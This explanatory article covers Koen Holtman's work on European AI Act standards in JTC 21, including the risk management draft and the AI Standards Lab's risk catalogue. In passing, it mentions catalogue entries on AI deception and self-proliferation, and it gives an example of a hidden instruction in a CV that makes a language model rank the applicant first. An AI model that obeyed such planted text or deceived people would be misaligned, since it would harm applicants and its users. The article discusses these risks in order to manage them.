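# Koen Holtman's work on the European standards for the EU AI Act

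## Holtman's role and what the committee was asked to write

Koen Holtman is an independent AI safety researcher from the Netherlands and one of the technical experts who have worked on the European standards for the EU's AI Act. The Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns high-risk AI systems. These are AI systems for certain uses or in certain products, such as recruitment software and medical devices, and they must meet a set of requirements before anyone may sell or use them. The Act sets out what these systems must achieve, but the EU leaves most of the detail on how to achieve it to technical standards. JTC 21, the joint committee on artificial intelligence of CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries, such as NEN in the Netherlands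 and DIN in Germany.

### Outcomes in the law, methods in the standards

The EU has used this arrangement since 1985, limiting many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to standards. The European Commission explained this in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI Act follows the same model and requires a high-risk AI system to have a CE mark, the mark that toys and phone chargers carry. In the talk *AI en standaarden*, Tadema (2024), a Dutch government adviser who sits on JTC 21, points out that a provider may apply the mark only after a conformity assessment has shown that the system meets the essential requirements.

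Accuracy shows why lawmakers might want the split. Article 15 of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" both for tools that rank job applicants and for tools that read X-rays. No single number fits both, and methods of measuring accuracy will probably change faster than the EU can amend a regulation. So the legislator fixed the outcome, and the Commission asked the standards writers to specify how providers should select, declare, measure and validate accuracy metrics. In an online overview of the process, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) describe this as a division of labour and add that the legislator expects the standards to change when the state of the art does.

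Harmonised standards are European standards that CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request to show how a provider can meet a legal requirement. A finished standard has no legal force until the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the EU, a step known as citation. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities and courts then presume that anyone who follows the cited standard meets the requirements it covers. According to the Commission's public questions and answers on the standards, this presumption of conformity leaves public authorities with the burden of disproving conformity. When the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act.

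Each harmonised standard must include an annex, Annex Z, that maps its clauses to the articles of the Act. If the standard leaves out a requirement or covers it only in part, Annex Z must list the gap. The provider has no presumption of conformity for anything in the gap and must interpret the law itself.

Using the standards is voluntary. A provider can instead work from the legal text, with the help of books, guides or a lawyer's opinion. Pouget and colleagues note that such material may appear earlier than the standards, or suit a particular situation better, but it does not bring the presumption of conformity. Tadema calls the harmonised standards the simplest way to comply, and one that also gives legal certainty. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about public access to standards for other products, that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and this legal weight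 makes it important who writes them.

The Act sets different obligations for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. A separate Code of Practice, which JTC 21 did not write, covers those obligations.

### The two requests

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission published its first draft of the AI Act. The Commission did not formally request standards until 22 May 2023, in decision C(2023)3215. The request was based on the draft law, and the standards were due by 30 April 2025.

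The Commission replaced it on 23 June 2025 with decision C(2025)3871. The text of the new decision, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), gives the reasons: the final Act now existed, so the request had to match it, and CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" in September 2024. The scope and the list of deliverables stayed the same. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the decision, and the request expires on 28 February 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025) use their own labels for the pair, M/593 for the request and M/613 for its amendment. (The overview that Holtman co-updated swaps the two Commission numbers in its entry for June 2025. The numbers given here follow the decision itself.)

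The request covers ten areas. Each corresponds to an article, or part of an article, of the Act:

| Area | Main provision |
|---|---|
| Risk management systems | Article 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | Article 10 |
| Record keeping through logging | Article 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | Article 13 |
| Human oversight | Article 14 |
| Accuracy | Article 15(3) |
| Robustness | Article 15(4) |
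| Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | Article 17 |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 |

For risk management, the area of Holtman's documented work, the Commission wants specifications that cover every element of Article 9. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and it describes risk management as a continuous, iterative process throughout the system's lifecycle. In all ten areas, a standard must contain, where applicable, methods for testing and verification, with criteria that an outsider can check objectively. It must also help protect health, safety and fundamental rights, the last of which product standards do not usually cover, and take account of the costs to small firms.

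The same few standards have to work for every kind of high-risk system, from exam grading to border control. The Commission concedes that the writers cannot always consider each intended purpose, but it wants at least "a range of technical solutions and options" that a provider can assess against the purpose of its own system. A list of options is therefore a natural form for part of a standard, and the committee planned a catalogue of risks and measures as an annex to the risk management text.

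The Commission's definition of "state of the art" is probably the condition that matters most to a safety researcher. Article 8 of the Act obliges providers to take the state of the art into account. The request defines it as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that practitioners accept as good practice, which is more conservative than someone who works on AI safety might expect. It "does not necessarily imply" research that is still experimental. Recent findings are not forbidden, but an expert who wants a new technique in the standard has to argue that it is already good practice, and a promising paper is weak evidence for that.

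JTC 21 could not simply take over existing international standards either. According to Tadema, its stated strategy was to adopt ISO and IEC standards where possible, adapt them where necessary and write its own as a last step. The Commission allows the first two only if the international text is compatible with the Act. It examined ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, for the quality management requirement and ruled it unsuitable because it uses a different concept of risk and has a different overall objective. The committee therefore needed people to write a good deal of new text.

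### The committee's working groups

By Tadema's count, JTC 21 had a little over thirty documents in its work programme in October 2024. Some have no direct connection with the request. Five working groups share the work.

Working Group 1, the Strategic Advisory Group, deals with how the standards fit together. DIN's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one of the group's projects, a guide to the whole set that will itself carry no presumption of conformity. Working Group 2, on operational aspects, handles three of the central items: risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It is convened by Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized firms. Working Group 3 covers engineering aspects, including datasets, bias and logging. Working Group 4 covers foundational and societal aspects, and its main project in 2024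 was a framework for trustworthiness. Working Group 5 handles cybersecurity.

Commission officials attend as observers. They advise on the law and comment on drafts, but they do not take part in the drafting.

### Holtman's documented roles

Holtman founded Holtman Systems Research and, before working on the standards, published research on how to design AI systems that accept correction from people.

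Holtman's first dated step towards standards work came in March 2023, two months before the Commission adopted its first request. It was a pilot project he led at the AI Safety Camp, where volunteers form teams to work on AI safety projects. The pilot became the AI Standards Lab. In a recruitment notice with a deadline of 21 January 2024, the Lab said its current project was to speed up the writing of AI safety standards in JTC 21. It was looking for two or three full-time analysts, who did not have to live in the EU. They would review the safety literature and turn it into contributions to the standards, so people without a seat on the committee could write material for it.

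The Lab's aims and the Commission's request overlapped only in part. The Lab planned to concentrate on frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones, and its subjects included catastrophic risks. The request concerns systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for. It covers a frontier model when a provider builds the model into a hiring tool, for example, and the harms in that case are mostly to applicants.

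The May 2024 edition of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for JTC 21, credits "Koen Holtman (NL)" with a style guide for people who wanted to contribute to the risk management standard in Working Group 2. In June 2025, Holtman and Tekla Emborg, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, updated the overview of the standards process that Hadrien Pouget first wrote in 2023. The overview describes Holtman as a "standards expert at the AI Standards Lab".

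None of these documents gives the year Holtman joined JTC 21, but the newsletter shows that Holtman was contributing by May 2024. None mentions NEN either, although the "(NL)" makes an appointment through the Dutch body likely, given how experts reach the committee. No public record of a role in 2026 has been found. Holtman may have stopped, or may still be contributing without being named, since ordinary experts rarely appear in public documents.

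### Appointment, duties and confidentiality

Experts normally join JTC 21 through a national standards body. In the Netherlands, they do so through NEN's committee on AI and big data. Companies, public bodies and civil society groups can join a national committee, typically for a fee. Members of the NEN committee decide the Dutch position on each draft, which determines the Dutch vote. They can also help write the standards as experts in JTC 21's working groups. CEN and CENELEC do not pay experts for their time.

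CEN and CENELEC's *Code of Conduct for delegates, experts and observers* commits everyone to work "for the net benefit of the European community", and experts in a working group are not supposed to act as delegates of a country or company. Pouget and colleagues read this as a duty that may require experts to set aside the preferences of whoever pays their salary, travel and fees. The code does not say this explicitly, and its enforcement is mild. If someone misbehaves, the chair or convenor issues a reminder, and if it happens again, informs the body that appointed the person. Outsiders can hardly check whether experts fulfil this duty. According to the Commission, even the committee's internal platform records only which national body appointed an expert, not their employer or client.

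When participants use meeting information that is not in the official minutes, the code forbids them to reveal who else attended, or whom those people work for, unless those people consent. The internal regulations of CEN and CENELEC add that working documents should not be shared outside the cooperating bodies. Experts also assign the rights to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, but they may keep using their own material as long as this does not harm the joint work. This last rule is important for the Lab because it allows contributors to publish what they submitted, though not what the working group then did with it.

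Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents made public. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the court ruling on access to finished standards does not cover them. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

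For now, nobody outside the committee can trace a clause of a JTC 21 draft to the person who proposed it. This would be difficult even with full minutes, because a draft leaves the working group only when the experts agree on it unanimously or, failing that, by consensus, and they may rewrite it again after the national bodies have commented. A paragraph that Holtman submitted could have survived intact, lost its main point in a compromise, or been cut. The newsletter credits Holtman for the style guide, which helps other people write contributions and is not part of any standard.

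## Writing safety knowledge into the risk management standard

Working Group 2 outlined the risk management standard in the spring of 2024. After the group met in Berlin for a full day on 8 April, ETUC reported that it was close to agreeing on a table of contents. Some requirements would come from Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, and others would reflect the state of the art under Article 8(1). An annex provisionally titled "Risk Catalogue" would describe that state of the art by listing risk sources, the harms they can lead to and possible measures against them.

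Article 9 is mostly about process. A provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, and keep doing so with data collected after the sale. It must then, in this order, design out risks as far as technically feasible, add protective measures against those that remain, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand.

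A provider could follow all of this conscientiously and still miss a risk it had never heard of, because Article 9 contains very little about how AI systems fail. The catalogue was supposed to supply that knowledge, and Holtman's documented work on the standard concerns this part. Contributors were already drawing on PLOT4ai, a public library of AI threats by Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer based in the Netherlands. The group also expected to borrow from ISO standards on risk management for medical devices.

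### Two meanings of "risk"

JTC 21 was writing the logging standard jointly with ISO/IEC but declined to do the same for risk management. In September 2024, ETUC attributed this to "the specificities of the European context", without giving further detail. The committee had already adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, as a European standard, but that text could not meet the Act's requirements.

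Commission officials had explained why in a presentation on 30 May 2024. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) lists several problems with ISO/IEC 23894 and with ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. Both focus more on the organisation than on the product, offer guidance where a harmonised standard needs clear requirements, leave technical gaps, and define risk differently from the AI Act.

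The officials contrasted the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of a harm, with definitions of risk as the effect of uncertainty on an expected result, where the deviation can be good or bad. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software sometimes rejects qualified people because of their age. Under the second kind of definition, the company may well treat this as a risk to its own objectives, such as revenue and reputation, and it can lower that risk by insuring itself against lawsuits. Under the Act's definition, the insurance does not reduce the risk, because it does not protect the applicants, and the company still has to deal with it.

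The Act's definition of risk matches the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in product standards, so the dispute was not really between Europe and ISO. ISO has one tradition for making products safe and another for helping organisations manage uncertainty, and the international AI standards had followed the second.

The experts in JTC 21 apparently disagreed about the definition of risk too. By September 2024, Working Group 2 had set up separate groups on terminology, risk acceptability, and integration with existing risk management frameworks. In December, ETUC listed the definition among the "difficulties raised during standard preparation" that the Commission's amended request would clear up. By then the committee had little room to choose a different definition, because the Act was in force and contained one.

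The resulting draft, prEN 18228, follows the Act. According to the preview in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the draft takes its definition of risk from Guide 51 and is not intended for managing risks that organisations themselves face. It covers ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management in organisations, in a one-page annex. The drafters added interference with fundamental rights to Guide 51's definition of harm, which an international committee would have had less reason to do. In their example, someone who reads another person's private information without consent has interfered with a right even if the other person suffers no loss.

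### Holtman's style guide

Holtman wrote the style guide for newcomers who wanted to contribute to the Risk Catalogue. In it, he explained how to make an entry as useful as possible as an expert's submission to JTC 21, and gave many tips on the jargon of standards. ETUC thought the tips might also help people on other standards projects.

The newsletter gives no examples of the jargon, but the definition of "AI system" in prEN 18228 illustrates it. The drafters copied the definition from the Act and replaced "may" with "can", because in a European standard "may" gives permission and "can" states a possibility. They also removed the opening words "means a", since a definition in a standard has to be able to replace the term it defines in a sentence. A machine learning researcher would be unlikely to guess either rule, and text that ignores them makes work for an editor who may have hundreds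 of other comments to process.

Holtman designed the guide so that experts inside JTC 21 could share it freely with experts outside. Drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot see the text they are contributing to. But they can learn the required form from the guide, write an entry alone or in a group, and pass it to an expert who submits it. The drawback is that they may spend weeks on a topic that the working group has already covered or dropped.

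### From research papers to "risk checklists"

The AI Standards Lab organised this kind of outside writing. According to its recruitment notice, it wanted to hire analysts to turn the safety literature into standards language, using an internal style guide. They would produce "risk checklists" of risk sources, harms and risk management measures. The style guide may be an earlier version of the one Holtman prepared for JTC 21, but this is undocumented.

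Besides research papers, the Lab planned to have its analysts convert relevant parts of a risk management profile for general-purpose AI, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, into text for the standard. It also invited safety researchers who wanted their results in official standards to get in touch. It offered analysts 25 to 35 dollars an hour for 8 to 12 months, though it was still looking for funding to scale up. With the help of hired analysts, an unpaid committee expert could submit far more text than they could write alone.

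The Lab's checklists have the same three headings as the Risk Catalogue that Working Group 2 described a few months later, but the idea of a checklist may well have come from the committee. A status table that ETUC published in September 2024 shows that the committee's work programme had contained an item called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management" before the risk management standard superseded it.

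### The October 2024 catalogue

The best public evidence of what the Lab's text looked like is an October 2024 paper that Holtman wrote with five others. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risk sources and measures for general-purpose AI. Holtman and his co-authors wanted to produce self-contained text that people could insert directly into standards and codes of practice. The entries cover model development, evaluations, attacks and failure modes, agency (including deception and self-proliferation), deployment, cybersecurity, and the impacts of AI.

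Every entry in the catalogue has a title, a description and a type, which is either "risk source" or "risk management measure". A risk source can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, and a measure is designed to lower risk. Some items have elements of both. A safety benchmark, for example, helps find problems, but an inaccurate one can lead a provider to believe that a system is safe when it isn't, so the catalogue also has entries on the weaknesses of benchmarks.

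The description explains what a measure is, as a dictionary or introductory textbook would, but not whether or when to use it. Gipiškis and colleagues accept that a regulation needs such instructions, but they wanted to keep the discussion of what measures are separate from the discussion of when to use them. This seems sensible for a committee that works by consensus. Experts from a large software company and a consumer group can probably agree on what red teaming is (people deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) long before they agree on who should have to do it. However, this approach leaves the most contentious part of a standard unwritten.

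The paper uses the Commission's definition of the state of the art and labels measures "Experimental" when researchers do not yet know their drawbacks well. It never applies this label to risk sources. Gipiškis and colleagues believe that knowledge of all the risk sources they list belongs to the state of the art. They don't argue for this at length, and a sceptical committee member could object that some entries, such as those on self-proliferation, rest on much thinner evidence than those on bias. Still, there is a practical reason to treat risk sources and measures differently. A provider that checks for a nonexistent risk wastes some time, whereas an immature measure can give people a false sense of safety.

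The six authors placed the whole catalogue in the public domain. Anyone may copy the text into another document, change it and leave out the attribution. They also avoided copying significant pieces of text from their sources. This matters in standards work because contributors cannot sign over rights they don't own.

The paper states that its catalogue is not exhaustive and that readers should not assume anything derived from it is either. The catalogue does not rank risks by likelihood or severity, and its categories overlap because they are only meant to help readers find entries. It also mostly omits measures that ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and two information security standards already describe. This is reasonable for readers who have those standards, but JTC 21 could not rely on ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 23894 for the purposes of the Act, so it would have had to supply some of the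 missing measures itself.

### From general-purpose models to high-risk systems

The catalogue covers general-purpose AI, while the Commission's request covers high-risk systems, so the paper could not serve as an annex to prEN 18228 without adaptation. Gipiškis and colleagues write that their entries can also apply to some systems with a narrower scope. Some entries carry over to high-risk systems better than others.

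The format carries over completely, as does the definition of risk, which the paper takes from the Act. Entries on data, bias, privacy, testing and cybersecurity apply to a recruitment tool with almost no changes. Entries on model behaviour become relevant when a provider builds a high-risk system on top of a language model, for example if a hidden instruction in a CV can make the model rank the applicant first.

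Other entries fit badly. A firm that rents a language model from a large developer cannot change how the developer trained it, so it cannot use most of the training measures. Entries on weapons have little to do with grading exams. The bigger problem is probably that the catalogue does not cover what typically goes wrong in hiring, in credit scoring and at the border, so someone would still have to write that down. Article 9 is about the risks of a particular system used for its intended purpose, while the catalogue is organised around the life cycle of a model.

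### One entry turned into a requirement

The first entry in the catalogue, on documenting data, is simple enough to follow all the way:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Risk management measure, without the "Experimental" label |
| Title | "Documentation of data collection, annotation, maintenance practices" |
| What it is | Detailed documentation of how people collect, annotate and maintain a dataset, including possible unintentional misuse and advice on using the data |
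| What it achieves | More transparency, advance knowledge of the dataset's limitations, and help in choosing the right dataset |

The entry tells the reader that developers *can* document these things. In a European standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a mere possibility, so a provider that ignored the entry would not break any rule. To make it binding, a drafter would have to write something like this:

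> **This is an illustration, not text from any draft.** For each dataset that the provider uses to train, validate or test the AI system, the provider shall document:
>
> a) the origin of the data and the method of collection;
> b) the method of annotation, including the instructions to annotators;
> c) the procedure for correcting and updating the dataset;
> d) the known limitations of the dataset for the intended purpose of the AI system;
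> e) uses for which the dataset is unsuitable.
>
> The provider shall complete this documentation before first using the dataset and shall revise it after every change to the dataset.
>
> To verify compliance, the assessor confirms that each dataset has a dated record covering items a) to e).

Nearly every change from the entry to the clause is a decision someone could dispute. "In detail" had to be removed because two assessors could disagree about how much detail is enough. The new deadline would hurt a small firm that has used the same data for years without keeping records. The words "that the provider uses" also narrow the clause considerably. If a firm builds its recruitment tool on someone else's language model, the clause covers the CVs the firm collected for testing but not the text the developer used to train the model. A consumer group might call that a loophole, and the firm would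 reply that it cannot document data it has never seen.

The clause might not belong in the risk management standard, prEN 18228, because JTC 21 has a separate draft for data governance, prEN 18284. ETUC described that draft's scope in February 2026 as including data collection and preparation. In prEN 18228, the measure would fit better as an option, where providers must consider it and record why they did or did not use it. This is weaker than requiring the measure, but it fits the Commission's request for a range of options.

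### What happened to the Risk Catalogue

Drafting took much longer than the 2024 plan implied. Renaud di Francesco, who chaired the task group for the standard, died suddenly at the end of 2024. By February 2025 the committee had sent the Commission a working text of this standard and five others, and ETUC expected a vote on a committee draft soon. In December 2025 the group was still finishing its review of more than 400 reconsideration requests, in which participants ask for another look at how the editor proposes to settle a comment.

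The group dropped the catalogue from the standard because of the delay. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the group had set earlier contributions aside to speed up the standard, and would build on them in a separate Risk Catalogue project starting in 2026. The group finished its draft that month and sent it to the Commission. The 71-page draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026. In Germany, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German and English version as open for comment from 11 September to 11 November.

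The draft keeps something of the original idea in Annex A, which gives examples of hazards with related risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. But the annex is only about five pages long, it is informative (it sets no requirements), and its title does not mention measures. The draft also uses "hazard" where the Lab's paper uses "risk source". Gipiškis and colleagues had noted that other standards use "hazard" for essentially the same concept and that they had no strong opinion on the choice, so this would have been easy to change. The borrowing from medical devices is easier to see, since the draft takes its definition of "risk management file" directly from EN ISO 14971, the medical device standard.

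Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg dated July 2026, lists a technical report under development called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management", which has no number yet. This could be the separate project for the catalogue. The subject fits, but no source confirms this. The title is identical to that of the old item that the risk management standard superseded. In the CEN and CENELEC project database, to which the data sheet links, the checklist also has a lower project number than the standard, which suggests that its record is older. Either the committee has revived the old item for the catalogue, or nobody deleted it.

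If the catalogue ends up in a technical report, it will lose some influence. Neither a technical report nor an informative annex is binding, but every provider that uses the standard gets the annex with it, while they would have to look for the report separately.

No public source shows that JTC 21 used the Lab's text, either in the draft or in the contributions it set aside. ETUC's newsletters name PLOT4ai as a source for the catalogue and Holtman as the author of the style guide, but they do not mention the Lab's paper. That omission is weak evidence either way, because the Lab expressly allowed people to copy its text without credit. A published checklist report would be better evidence, because anyone could compare its wording with the paper's.

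## Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Even with a catalogue of risks and measures, a provider still has to decide when it has done enough. Article 9(5) of the Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider's measures to be such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has applied its measures. This requirement does not specify who judges the risk or to whom it must be acceptable.

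*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, an article from before the final negotiations, called the Commission's approach to acceptability unworkable. It argued for amendments that would bring in reasonableness, costs and benefits, more involvement of stakeholders and guidance from regulators. The Act's final wording is a little softer than the proposal. It covers "relevant" residual risk where the Commission had written "any", and it requires providers to design out risks as far as "technically feasible" rather than "as far as possible". It still does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

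### What a standard could add

The overview that Holtman updated with Tekla Emborg in 2025 uses this gap as its main example of how a standard can clarify the Act. Pouget and colleagues list five things a standard could do:

- specify to whom the risk must be acceptable;
- explain how to make the judgement, for example with a team whose members know the application area, what society expects there, and the state of the art in AI;
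- set out when the state of the art calls for consulting stakeholders, and how to design the consultation;
- describe suitable techniques for estimating residual risk in a given situation;
- provide checklists of risks, hazards and considerations that a competent practitioner should know.

The list does not include a numerical limit like those used in food safety. There, experts can determine that the risk of lead poisoning from a certain food is acceptable if a lab test on a representative sample finds less than a set number of parts per million. Non-experts can then run the test and get a safe result. Pouget and colleagues think the AI standards are unlikely to contain similar numbers because the Act covers too many different kinds of system and nobody has decades or centuries of experience with these products. Providers will therefore probably need expert judgement to follow the standards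 correctly.

The point about diversity seems right for a standard that has to cover both exam grading and border control. It is a reason not to set one number for everything, but it doesn't rule out a number for hiring tools alone. A further difficulty, which they don't mention, is that the error rate of a hiring tool can change with the people who apply, while the lead content of a batch of food is the same whoever eats it.

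### A technical step with a moral part

In the AI Standards Lab's 2024 catalogue, Gipiškis and colleagues describe the acceptability judgement as part of a repeated safety engineering process. A team identifies risk sources, evaluates the risks, and chooses measures or changes the product. It then decides whether to release the product. If it does, it keeps watching for new risks and repeats the process.

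Gipiškis and colleagues consider the acceptability step arguably the hardest for general-purpose AI, because it combines technical and moral judgement. Engineers can estimate how often a system fails. But Gipiškis and colleagues argue that under the AI Act, neither the engineers nor their managers should decide unilaterally how much failure is morally acceptable. They should investigate what society as a whole finds acceptable. In a mature field, this may take five minutes with a standard that the legislator has approved. At the edge of innovation, no such standard exists, although legislators and standards writers can try to define tools and processes that make the investigation easier. The paper doesn't specify whom a provider should ask.

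### Systems that nobody can verify

Holtman had written about a more extreme version of the problem in a comment on *Seeking Paid Case Studies on Standards*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, Holden Karnofsky offered to pay for case studies of safety standards in other industries. A reader commented that no one really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and that experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. Holtman replied that this was less of an obstacle than the reader thought: "Deciding not to agree is always an option."

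He meant that if a committee's experts cannot agree on any evidence-based method for verifying that a type of system is safe enough, their fallback is a standard that gives such systems no way to comply. Usually the standard will do this implicitly, by leaving the method out. A company that must comply before selling in the EU then cannot sell the system there, or let it interact with EU residents over the internet. Holtman thought systems known to be "radioactively unpredictable" would be the easiest cases, because the experts would quickly agree that they had no method to offer.

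Holtman probably wrote this in mid-2023, because Karnofsky's post is from 26 May and Holtman left another comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of it on 4 June. In the reply on verification, Holtman says he is "currently in the JTC21 committee". If that date is right, he was on the committee about a year before the newsletter that credits him with the style guide.

The fallback works well for a standard that prescribes a test for each type of product, but less well for one that prescribes a process and lets the provider set its own criteria, because a provider can go through the process with almost any system. Disagreement may also lead a working group to drop controversial material to get a draft through, as Pouget and colleagues note, and the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for. The provider is then left to interpret the law on its own rather than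 facing a ban. Holtman acknowledged in the comment that a company unable to comply with the standards would have other legal options, though none that would let it evade all expert scrutiny.

However, his conclusion has support in the law itself. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads Article 9 to mean that a provider should not deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures cannot reduce its risk to an acceptable level.

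Most high-risk systems work most of the time and fail some people, but they are not extremely unpredictable. Holtman admitted that deciding when such systems are safe enough to ship is complicated, with or without standards, and referred readers to section 14 of a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with the breadth of human intelligence). The paper is almost certainly *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), whose section 14 covers moving from a mathematical safety proof to a real machine.

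His example there is a bridge. The designer simulates it under many conditions and requires that the force on every steel part stay below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor, say 3. That factor has to allow for several uncertainties. The steel manufacturer has good figures on how much the strength of its beams varies. Statistics on storms, earthquakes and future traffic are less reliable, especially for extreme values. Oscillations are even harder to account for, because wind, bridge deck and traffic can amplify each other's effects in ways that simulations capture poorly. Holtman expects worse feedback loops in AI that learns by interacting with people.

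The designer can still settle on a number by relying on what Holtman calls a safety culture, a set of written and unwritten rules, based on consensus, for making decisions when science gives no definite answer. Unlike academics, who can discuss such problems indefinitely, practitioners have to ship the design or abandon it. A safety culture's rules reflect values. Car designers accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft designers do, and some safety cultures focus more on limiting liability than on protecting people.

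This makes the contrast with lead in food less sharp than it looks in the overview, since even a simple numerical limit can depend on a lot of expert judgement. But in food safety, experts made that judgement once for everyone, whereas an AI provider has to make it for its own product.

### An example: 10,000 job applicants

Take a tool that screens applications for a large employer. All the numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 applicants, 8,000 belong to group A and 2,000 to group B, and in both groups 32% are qualified. The tool rejects everyone who is unqualified, but it also wrongly rejects 2% of all applicants in group A and 5% in group B. The provider has two ideas for improving it:

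| Version | Wrongly rejected, group A | Wrongly rejected, group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 160 (2%) | 100 (5%) | 260 |
| Retrained | 200 (2.5%) | 60 (3%) | 260 |
| As built, but a recruiter rereads every rejected application | 80 (1%) | 50 (2.5%) | 130 |

The original gap is real, since chance would almost never produce a difference of three percentage points in groups this large. Retraining saves 40 people in group B but loses 40 in group A. Rereading the 7,060 applications the tool rejects helps both groups. At three minutes each, this would take a recruiter about 350 hours, or 2.7 hours for every qualified applicant saved.

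It cannot calculate which version is acceptable. Someone who only counts wrongly rejected people will see no difference between the first two versions, while someone who cares about equal treatment will prefer the retrained one. Rereading halves the harm, but applicants in group B remain 2.5 times as likely to suffer it. As for the 350 hours, Teichmann interprets the Act using a principle from safety regulation that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, providers must keep reducing risk until a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefits. This helps, but people can disagree about what counts as grossly disproportionate.

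Even the percentages depend on choices. The wrongful rejections in group B are five per cent of all applicants in that group, but almost one in six of its *qualified* applicants, compared with one in sixteen in group A. Someone also had to decide who was qualified before the wrongful rejections could be counted.

### What prEN 18228 asks of the provider

According to the preview at iTeh Standards, the draft risk management standard contains no acceptable levels of risk, so a provider that uses it must set its own objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. The wording of this requirement is nearly identical to a sentence in the scope of ISO 14971, the medical device standard, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". The approach therefore already existed in the medical device field, which is much older and has plenty of experience and test data.

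The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that is accepted in a given context, based on "the current values of society". On paper, the provider therefore judges whether a risk is acceptable by society's values rather than its own. Clause 4.4 covers the process for setting acceptability criteria, with separate parts for individual residual risks and the overall residual risk. A one-page annex covers objective evidence for the criteria.

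Under the draft's definitions, people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood can count as a vulnerable group, which probably includes many job applicants assessed by the hiring tool. Severity does not have to be a number. The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which can lawfully be interfered with under certain conditions. If the tool's treatment of group B amounted to unlawful discrimination, a low total would presumably not make it acceptable.

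### Should there be numbers after all?

Two companies with identical hiring tools could follow this draft and reach opposite conclusions about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, each with well-documented criteria. A numerical limit would prevent that. An outside assessor could check it, and it would be harder to loosen under commercial pressure. Veale makes a related complaint in *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* about deciding how certain an AI system should be before it warns its user. If standards bodies leave this decision to providers, he writes, "they are not really placing a standard on the market at all".

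Hiring has a well-known numerical test. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The invented tool passes this test because it selects 30% of group A and 27% of group B, a ratio of 0.9. Yet it is 2.5 times as likely to wrongly reject a qualified applicant from group B as one from group A. A provider that relied on the ratio alone would have no reason to retrain the tool or reread anything.

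That is a reason not to let one threshold replace the whole judgement. Thresholds can still be part of it, and a later standard for hiring tools could well use several as minimum requirements. For now, the Act requires providers to set their test thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to choose a threshold just because the finished tool meets it.

### Should a standards committee decide at all?

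Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, has a more basic objection. In a note on the Commission's original proposal, he identifies value choices in nearly all of the Act's requirements, such as whose risks count, whether to consult the people affected, and whether stereotyping is a harm even when nobody loses a job because of it. He considers standards bodies "extremely unrepresentative" of broader, non-technical interests and wants lawmakers to rethink how much policy they delegate to these bodies. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) likewise finds that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make such decisions when fundamental rights are at stake.

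One answer is that the committee has not decided how much risk is acceptable, since prEN 18228 sets no levels. Veale anticipated this answer and argues that leaving the choice to providers is also a value choice, because the standard then gives the provider's choice the presumption of conformity.

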